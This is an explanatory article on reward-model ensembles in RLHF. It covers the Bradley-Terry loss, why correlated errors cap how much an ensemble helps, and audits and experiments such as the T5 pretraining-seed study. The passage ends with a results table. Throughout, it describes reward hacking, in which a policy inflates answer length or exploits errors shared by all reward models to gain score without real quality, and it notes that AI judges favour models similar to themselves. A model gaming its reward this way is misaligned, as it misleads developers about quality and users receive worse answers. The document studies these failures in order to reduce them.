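# Shared errors in reward-model ensembles, and whether sequential training makes the errors differ

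## Reward models, ensembles and boosting in brief

A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score meant to predict human preference. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people cannot read and rate every answer that a training run produces. The language model whose answers the scores select or shape is called the *policy*, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A well-known weakness of RLHF is that the reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it for long enough learns to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

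A common defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models by a fixed rule. If one member overrates a bad answer and the others do not, the average is closer to the truth than that member's score. Averaging does not remove *shared errors*, which all members make on the same answer. Reward models often share training data and a *pretrained base*, the language model from which developers fine-tune them. Boosting, an older machine-learning technique, trains models in sequence, training each one to correct the errors of those before it, so it is a natural candidate for producing models that err differently. Few experiments have tried boosting on reward models, so much of the case for and against it relies on theory or on results from other kinds of classifier.

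### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data of a reward model consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt x and two answers to it: y⁺, which a judge preferred, and y⁻, which the judge rejected. To get from choices to scores, practitioners assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as eʳ, where r is the score, turns this into a function of the score difference alone:

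P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training minimises the log loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2 points. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little to further learning.

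The function r is usually a pretrained language model with an added linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The developer fine-tunes this model on the pairs, most commonly in a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert. Preference sets often hold only tens of thousands of pairs, so most of a reward model's ability to recognize features of a text, such as its tone, its layout or whether a claim is plausible, has to come from the pretrained model.

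Reward models predict human preferences with moderate accuracy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models from T5, a family of Google language models. On held-out pairs of summaries, the smallest models, with 220 million parameters, picked the summary people had preferred 65.8% of the time, and the largest, with 3 billion, did so 71.4% of the time.

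### How a policy uses the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n*, which samples n answers from the policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but shifts the distribution of answers that users see. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64.

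Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To stop the policy from drifting without limit, the objective subtracts a KL penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Reinforcement learning typically ends at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n.

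The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). If the reward model overrates one answer by an amount e, that answer's probability relative to its competitors is too high by a factor of exp(e/λ), which is about 7.4 when e = 1 and λ = 0.5. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but a point of reward given in error has the same effect on the policy as a correct one. Eisenstein and colleagues treat the penalty as a complement to better reward models, since it does not correct the errors themselves.

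Both methods lead towards answers unlike the training pairs. The reward model learned from a fixed set of answers, often generated by a different language model. Taking the highest-scoring of n answers, or raising probabilities in line with the score, draws from the upper end of the score range, which contains both very good answers and badly overrated ones. A larger n or a smaller λ pushes the selection further out, where there are fewer comparable training pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to this region. The T5 reward models of one size had nearly equal held-out accuracy but diverged on the answers that optimisation produced.

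### Reward hacking: the case of length

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward-model score by exploiting the model's errors, without a matching gain in real quality. Answer length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on three preference sets. On WebGPT, a collection of human judgements about long answers to open questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Within bins, only 2% of the WebGPT gain remained, compared with 27% on a set of dialogues and 53% on technical questions, where the answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

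A further experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour long answers, so the similar results are better evidence that the reward model added little beyond length than that either policy really improved.

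The problem persists in models released since 2023. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a reward model released in 2025. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, its answers doubled in length but its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, point out that extra tokens can improve coverage and justification, or can raise a score without improving the answer. The error is the part of the reward for length that exceeds the value of the added text.

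A bias of this kind can arise without anyone deliberately putting it into the data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on data with no explicit preference for length, and attributes it to the training objective. If this is right, a second reward model trained with the same loss on the same pairs should acquire much the same bias.

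### Rules for combining scores

Four rules for combining the members' scores are common: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The median reduces the influence of a single extreme score. The minimum prevents any overestimate that at least one member avoids. Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes *disagreement*, the spread of the members' scores on one answer. Eisenstein and colleagues compared all four rules and found small differences. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount, the combined score is too high by that amount under all four rules.

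Three of the rules also have a technical problem. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, so training doesn't determine the constant, and each ensemble member may end up with a different one.

These constants are harmless when the ensemble uses the mean. They raise or lower the mean score of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so best-of-n picks the same answer as before, and they cancel in the formula for the optimal policy when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. They can change the results of the other rules. For example, three members might score two answers, A and B, to one prompt. The first member gives them 2 and 1, the second 1.5 and 1, and the third 0 and 1. Shifting the first member's scores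 down by 10 and the second member's up by 10 does not change the loss.

| Rule | A and B before the shift | Winner | A and B after the shift | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.17 and 1.00 | A | 1.17 and 1.00 | A |
| Median | 1.50 and 1.00 | A | 0.00 and 1.00 | B |
| Minimum | 0.00 and 1.00 | B | −8.00 and −9.00 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.32 and 1.00 | B | −6.84 and −7.16 | A |

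The shift leaves each member's ranking of the two answers unchanged but reverses the ranking under three of the four rules. After the shift, the minimum equals the first member's score for each answer, and the median equals the third member's.

Eisenstein and colleagues anchor the scores by adding a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss. Adding a constant C to both scores changes the sum inside the bracket by 2C, so the penalty is smallest when each pair is centred on zero, which gives all members roughly the same reference point. Reward models that learn from absolute ratings of single answers need no anchor, because the ratings already fix the reference point. Members' scores can also differ in scale. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract a mean from each member's scores and divide by a scale factor, both fitted on separate calibration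 data, but they caution that such a global correction does not automatically remove offsets tied to particular prompts.

### Ways of making the members differ

The way to get several reward models that takes the least compute is to fine-tune one pretrained base several times with different random seeds. The members of such a *fine-tuning-seed ensemble* differ in details such as the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the added layer, but they share everything the base learned in pretraining.

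The members of a *pretraining-seed ensemble* are built on separately pretrained base models, each with a different seed for the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. Training such an ensemble takes far more compute than varying only the fine-tuning seed. In the T5 experiments it protected better against reward hacking, though some hacks still worked on every member.

Weight averaging merges the ensemble members into a single *weight-averaged reward model*, whose parameters are the mean of several fine-tuned models' parameters. It takes no more compute to run than one member, but it returns only one score, so it doesn't show how much the members disagree. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists it among several alternatives to a full ensemble that need less compute. Another attaches many scoring layers to a single shared network.

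*Boosting* gives each model a different training target instead of relying on chance to make the models differ. The models, called *components*, are trained in sequence. Each one trains on the *residual*, the part of the training signal that earlier components fail to fit, and the final score is a weighted sum of all the outputs. A later component therefore corrects the sum before it and may not be a usable reward model by itself.

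### Different scores and different errors

Making scores differ is not enough for any of these methods to help. Let q(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and let a model's error be its score minus q, after putting all models on a common scale and removing constants that depend only on the prompt. Suppose two reward models both overrate long answers by one point, but one also adds 0.3 for bulleted lists and the other subtracts 0.3. Their scores differ on every answer that contains a list, but a policy that writes longer answers still gains the full point from their average.

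Afrin and Shihab prove the general version of this. Disagreement reflects only the part of the errors that is specific to individual members. Detecting an error that depends on the answer and is common to all members requires a measure of quality beyond their scores. *Error correlation*, the degree to which two models' deviations from true quality rise and fall together over a stated set of answers, determines how much averaging can reduce the error. The set of answers matters because two models may err almost independently on held-out pairs but make the same mistake on the long, list-filled answers that a policy learns to produce.

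Combining varied reward models does not guarantee protection against reward hacking. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* takes it as established that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, partly because their members share errors.

The claim in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) rests on earlier work, including that of Eisenstein and colleagues, and a newer experiment also supports it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the average verdict of four language models from different developers, including the policy itself. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judges were prompted language models with no training on preference pairs. The result also does not prove that all four had the same blind spot, because one judge's large error can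 raise the average.

The question for boosting is whether components trained in sequence make less correlated errors than models that differ only in their seed, on the answers a policy finds. Both sets must use the same preference pairs and the same pretrained base. A weight-averaged model has no separate members whose errors could be correlated, so the comparison has to be between the error of its single score and the error of the boosted sum on those same answers.

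## How correlated errors limit an ensemble

How much averaging helps depends on the number of members and on the error correlation between them. Take J reward models with scores on a common scale, and let eⱼ be the error of model j on a randomly drawn answer to some prompt. Assume that every eⱼ has mean zero and variance s², and let ρ be the error correlation averaged over all pairs of models. The error of the mean score is ē = (e₁ + … + e_J)/J. Squaring the sum gives J products of an error with itself, which average s², and J(J − 1) products of two different models' errors, which average ρs². Dividing by J² gives

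Var(ē) = s² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With ρ = 0 the variance is s²/J, and with ρ = 1 it is s² for any J. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as J grows and the second approaches ρs², so adding models cannot bring the variance below ρs². The average correlation can also be negative, down to −1/(J − 1), where the errors cancel completely.

The *effective ensemble size* is the number of independent members that would give the same error variance. Setting s² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

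J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

As J grows, the effective size approaches a limit of 1/ρ. In one audit, Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models. Solving 4/(1 + 3ρ) = 1.5 gives ρ ≈ 0.56, so the limit is about 1.8. Adding any number of models with the same correlation would therefore raise the effective size by only about 0.3.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives the same levelling-off for accuracy. In its example, several models choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each model's log-odds for the right answer are normally distributed across questions. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, a single model is right 84% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56 between models, the formula gives 89% for four models and 91% for an unlimited number. Four independent models would reach 98%.

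### Shared error and disagreement

The simplest way to produce such a correlation is to write each error as eⱼ = c + uⱼ. The shared part c is the same for every member, and the parts uⱼ are specific to each member and independent of c and of one another. The correlation ρ is then the shared fraction of the variance, Var(c)/s². If D is the disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance of the members' scores from their average, then

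Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J and E[D] = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

Only the first formula contains the shared part. The two quantities add up to s², so disagreement equals the variance that averaging removes. For the four models above, with s = 1, the shared part has variance 0.56 and the specific part 0.44. The average has an error variance of 0.67, and the expected disagreement is 0.33.

Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one whose members disagree more therefore has the more accurate average. Yet high disagreement on an answer is often treated as a warning sign, and it does mean that some members are wrong about that answer. Discarding such answers, however, still leaves the ones that all members overrate alike. Disagreement can also come from the arbitrary offset in each member's scores for a given prompt.

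### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

The proof by Afrin and Shihab that detecting a shared error takes an outside measure of quality needs only a few lines. Write each member's score as

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, y)

where q is true quality and bⱼ is the member's offset for the prompt. Choose any function h(x, y) that averages to zero over the answers to each prompt. Now replace q with q + h, and replace every eⱼ with eⱼ − h. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, as does every difference between members. The error of the average, however, changes from ē to ē − h. Both descriptions fit the scores perfectly, and no statistic computed from the scores can favour one of them.

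Suppose every member scores long answers one point higher than short ones. The long answers may really be one point better, or length may add nothing to quality and the members may share a one-point error. Adding members or scoring more answers won't show which is true. One way to distinguish the two cases is to make assumptions about the structure of the errors. CARE, a published method, does this by modeling hidden factors behind several judges' scores. The other way is to measure quality from outside the ensemble, for example with human ratings, known solutions to mathematics problems, or tests that run a program.

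### Noise in the outside measure

An outside measure, or *anchor*, also has errors. Suppose it returns q + η, where η is random noise with variance τ². Each member's error measured against the anchor is then eⱼ − η. Because η is the same for every member, it adds τ² to every variance and covariance but doesn't change the members' disagreement, so it looks exactly like an error they share.

Afrin and Shihab simulated this with four members, s = 1 and ρ = 0.5, where the true variance of the average error is 0.625. With anchor noise as large as a single member's error, the estimate rose to 1.626. An auditor would calculate an effective size of about 1.2 from such data instead of the true 1.6.

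In their correction, the auditor computes each member's error against each of two anchors, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. Each anchor's noise appears in only one set, so it averages out of the covariance. In the simulation, this estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

The correction works only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. If an anchor overrates long answers just as the members do, subtracting its score cancels the shared error and biases the estimate the other way. A second anchor with the same error would add to this bias. Afrin and Shihab therefore favour anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out reward model.

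They also compared two reward models from different families, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, as possible anchors. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If the correction's conditions held, the two scores would share only true quality, so their correlation could not be negative. A trustworthy pair of anchors is therefore hardest to find for open-ended prompts, where reward models are most needed.

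### What a search over answers can exploit

Variance describes the error on a typical answer, whereas best-of-n favours answers with unusually large errors. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected *overstatement*, the amount by which the selected answer's ensemble score exceeds its true quality. Leaving aside offsets that apply to the whole prompt, it is at most

√(2v · log n)

The main assumption is that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The ensemble error z on each answer must satisfy E[exp(tz)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every t. The selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest of the n errors, so it is enough to bound the largest. For any t > 0, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the n exponentials, whose expectation is at most n · exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing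 by t bounds the expected maximum by (log n)/t + tv/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). The n answers need not be independent.

If the errors are normal, v is the variance of the average error. For s = 1 and n = 32, the bound takes these values:

| Ensemble | v | Effective size | Bound on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.63 |
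| Four models, ρ = 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Unlimited models, ρ = 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 1.96 |
| Four independent models | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.32 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of answers, n. Going from 32 to 1,024 answers doubles log n and multiplies every value in the last column by 1.41. The loss in true quality, compared with the best of the n answers, is at most twice the bound.

These are upper bounds. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and the loss in quality never exceeded 12%. Real errors may have heavier tails, in which case a variance estimate can greatly understate the risk. The bound also applies to a search that uses earlier scores to choose each new answer, provided the condition on the errors still holds given all the results so far. Afrin and Shihab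 do not claim that it applies to a policy that trains continuously against the ensemble.

### Audits of reward-model ensembles

The effective size of 1.5 comes from Afrin and Shihab's audit of existing reward models. Their ensemble of four had two models built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and they used a reward model from the Llama family as the anchor. Two small language models, SmolLM2 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, generated the answers to 200 test prompts. The estimated effective size was 1.56 on one generator's answers and 1.49 on the other's. For pairs of DeBERTa models, it was only 1.09 to 1.16.

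With best-of-32, replacing one DeBERTa model with the ensemble of four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 on SmolLM2's answers and from 1.27 to 0.69 on Qwen's. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The audit had only one anchor. Noise in the anchor may have made the effective size look too small, and errors the anchor shared with the ensemble may have made the effective size look too large. The audit also included only one ensemble of four, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adding members and how much from the particular models added.

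A second audit avoided both problems by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models on GSM8K, where each final answer can be checked against the known solution. SmolLM2 generated 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and 120 of those problems were used for the final test. Afrin and Shihab compared the plain mean with five other rules: the single best model, the minimum, the mean with a penalty for disagreement, weights fitted to the measured error covariances, and CARE.

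No rule clearly beat the plain mean. With all five models and all 32 answers, the mean selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, the penalty and the fitted weights each selected a correct answer on 13, CARE on 11 and the single best model on 9. These differences are well within sampling error. Combining models did help. The five together selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and their overstatement was 0.107 lower.

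The test had little power to separate the rules. SmolLM2 solved only 3% of the items, and on about 60% of the problems none of its 32 answers was right, so no rule could have succeeded there. Results from a single task and a single generator are also weak evidence about open-ended chat.

The variance formula helps explain why weighting gains so little. If all members have equal error variances and equal correlations, the best weights are equal. Unequal weights can do better when members share an error in different amounts. If one model overrates long answers by one point and another by two, doubling the first score and subtracting the second cancels the bias. But finding those weights requires an outside measure, and if the two models also have independent noise of equal variance, the combined score has five times that variance.

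Certifying an ensemble takes far more data than comparing rules. Afrin and Shihab derived a version of the search bound that replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a known score range and estimates the variance from pairs of answers. With 80 pairs from GSM8K, the allowance for estimation error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017, so the guarantee was valid but useless. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

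### Correlation between models from different developers

An obvious remedy for correlated errors is to combine models from different companies. The largest tests of this used prompted language models and fixed test questions, rather than reward models trained on preference pairs and answers found by a search.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli counted a verdict as an error when it differed from the human majority, and found a mean correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors. At that correlation, the formula gives the nine models an effective size of 2.18, with a ceiling of about 2.6 however many models are added.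 All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

Using models from different developers reduced the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family lowered the effective size to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

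The Kohli test closest to reward modelling used 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge must pick the better of two answers. The ensemble's effective size was 1.99, and its majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. Across all the tasks, established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, with one exception. That method, which was unstable, recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on another task.

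*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a broader survey, using a different measure. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often, as did accurate models that shared neither.

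Their third dataset resembles reward modelling more closely, because 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. When a human rating is taken as the truth, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies have a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from noise in the human rating, which enters both models' errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Its similarity measure is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

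Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without access to the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. An anchor from another company can therefore still favour mistakes it shares with the ensemble.

Low error correlation isn't enough for an ensemble to beat its best member if the members differ greatly in quality. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested all 455 combinations of three models from a pool of fifteen. On a hard benchmark, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. When the models had similar accuracy, combining different models beat combining repeated samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the repeated samples.

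### When every member fails at once

The variance of an ensemble's average depends only on the members' variances and pairwise correlations. But a policy gains most from answers that all members overrate, and pairwise correlations do not determine how common those answers are. Chen proves this last point for right-or-wrong answers and any ensemble of three or more members.

The pairwise correlations between judges' errors do not determine how often all the judges err together. Suppose three judges each err on half of all questions. If their errors are independent, all three err together on one question in eight. If instead the number of judges in error is always odd, and the four possible patterns (any one judge alone, or all three) are equally likely, all three err together on one question in four. If the number is always even, and the four possible patterns (no judges, or any two) are equally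 likely, all three never err together. In each case, every judge errs half the time and any two err together on a quarter of questions, so the pairwise correlation is zero.

Chen explains joint failures in real models by a "common shock", in which every model fails on a fraction π of questions and each fails independently with probability α on the rest. The rate at which all J models fail is then π + (1 − π)αᴶ, which never drops below π. The Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, instead predicts a rate that falls to zero as J grows when it is fitted to the same pairwise correlations.

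All 67 models in Chen's larger pool failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, a rate of 5.2%. The Gaussian model predicted 2.1% when fitted to the average correlation and 2.3% when fitted to every pair separately. With so few shared failures, the 95% interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

The answer format also mattered. For every graduate-level science question in multiple-choice form, at least one model answered correctly, perhaps because some model in a large pool will guess correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all models failed on 10 of 79 questions. A panel of language models graded these answers, so grading errors may have affected the count. Reward models also score free text, but they give scores on a scale, and nobody has yet measured their joint failures in this way. The sub-Gaussian condition in the search bound fills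 this gap by assuming a limit on how often the average can be far too high.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

One recent result appears to contradict the ceiling on effective size. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. It compares the policy's true expected reward after training on the average of J reward models with what training on true quality would achieve, and proves that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, with no floor.

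The theorem requires the reward models to be bounded and to be independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs. It also requires the average over that distribution to equal true quality for every prompt and answer. This last condition assumes that the models share no error, so c is zero.

Reward models fine-tuned with different seeds can meet the independence condition and still fail the other condition. Once the pretrained base and the preference pairs are fixed, each run is an independent draw. But if the base and the pairs lead every run to overrate long answers, the average over all possible seeds is q + c, where c is the shared bias. As the ensemble grows, it converges on q + c, and the policy converges on the one that is best for q + c. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work, and their experiments test other parts of the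 theory. The size of c for models from one pretrained base has to be measured experimentally.

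## What reward models with different seeds still share

If reward models built on one pretrained base make mostly the same mistakes, their disagreement will be a poor guide to where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement predicts error on summaries of Reddit posts. They copied a 417-million-parameter language model from DeepMind's Gopher family, replaced the last layer of each copy with a randomly initialised one that outputs a score, and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons. To add variety, they trained each model on its own random half of the comparisons, counting each comparison twice.

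They first used the ensemble for active learning, in which a program decides which pairs people should label next. The program drew 16 pairs at random, picked the one on which the members' predictions varied most, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on these pairs were not significantly more accurate than models trained on random pairs.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model, which they called the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, and checked whether the members disagreed more on pairs where the ensemble's prediction was further from the oracle's. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement therefore explained only about 13%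 of the variation in error.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to that model, which also limits how much the members can differ. They proposed pretraining several base models but did not try it. The weak correlation between disagreement and error may have another cause. Suppose the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance on every pair. The spread of their scores is then statistically independent of the error of their average, so the correlation is zero even though the members share no error. Disagreement can predict error only if the members vary more on some pairs than on others.

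Raw scores can also make ensemble members look more varied than they are. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and compared their scores on RewardBench, on a scale from 1 to 20. On chat prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the accepted answer averaged 4.22, while the variance of the gap between the accepted and rejected answers' scores averaged only 2.37. If a member's deviations on the two answers were independent and equally large, the second figure would be about twice the first. Most of the spread in raw scores therefore comes from offsets that a member adds to both answers, which don't change which answer it ranks higher. On reasoning prompts the two figures were 4.71 and 0.09, so the ten models gave almost identical gaps, which could happen whether they were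 right or wrong.

### Ensembles trained on a simulated judge

The most hopeful early result came from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024). Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels, mostly with 44 million parameters. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran every test with a random 25% of the labels reversed.

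"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares the mean of the members' scores with two conservative rules for combining them, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Its best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three rules improved the gold score of the final answers over that of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. As n grew, the gold score never fell under the two conservative rules, but it fell under the mean when the labels were noisy.

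Reward hacking was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules only reduced it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it with no visible loss of performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final gold score. Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

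The design helps explain why fine-tuning seeds did so well here. The gold model defines true quality, so its labels cannot be biased. The 25% of labels that were reversed follow no feature of the answers, so no member can learn from them that, say, longer answers are better. Reversed labels can still produce shared errors, because all five members train on the same ones. But the members' disagreement started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, which suggests that much of the error differed from seed to seed. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalizing their variance can detect such errors. During reinforcement learning on the noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5 times under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty.

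### Five pretrainings and five fine-tunings

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and varied the pretrained base as well. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each base five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), continuing a helpful dialogue, and summarising news. For the news task, the reward models learned from examples labelled for whether a summary was consistent with its source.

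On held-out data the 25 models were almost interchangeable. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on task and size. The differences appeared when each model chose the best of n answers and the other 24 scored its choice. For TL;DR with n = 64, the average scores were:

| Size of reward model | Random answer | Chosen answer, scored by the model that chose it | By others with the same pretraining | By models with a different pretraining |
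|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

A simple model of the errors makes these figures easier to read. Write a reward model's score as

r = q + c + b + f

where q is true quality, c is the error common to all 25 models, b is the error common to the five models with one pretraining, and f is the error of a single fine-tuning run. Assume that c, b and f are independent. A model tends to choose answers on which its own c, b and f are all high. Another model with the same pretraining shares c and b but has an unrelated f, so its score is lower by f. A model with a different pretraining shares only c, so its score is lower by b as well.

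Subtracting neighbouring columns gives an average f of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.25 for the three sizes, and an average b of 0.21, 0.40 and 0.28. At every size, the pretraining run therefore inflated the chosen answers' scores more than the fine-tuning run did. The rest of the gain over a random answer, 1.68 points for the largest models, combines real quality and c, and comparing the 25 models cannot separate the two.

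The same notation shows what each kind of ensemble can do. With five members, the error variance of the average is

fine-tuning seeds: Var(c) + Var(b) + Var(f)/5

pretraining seeds: Var(c) + Var(b)/5 + Var(f)/5

Both kinds leave Var(c) untouched. The advantage of separate pretrainings comes entirely from dividing Var(b) by five.

Reward models also agreed less often when they came from different pretraining runs. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not. For dialogue, the figures were 55% and 44%.

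### How much the ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and judged the results with a larger one, T5-XXL. The next table gives the win rate, the percentage of prompts on which the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same policy. The ensembles average their members' scores, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Task and size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
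|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

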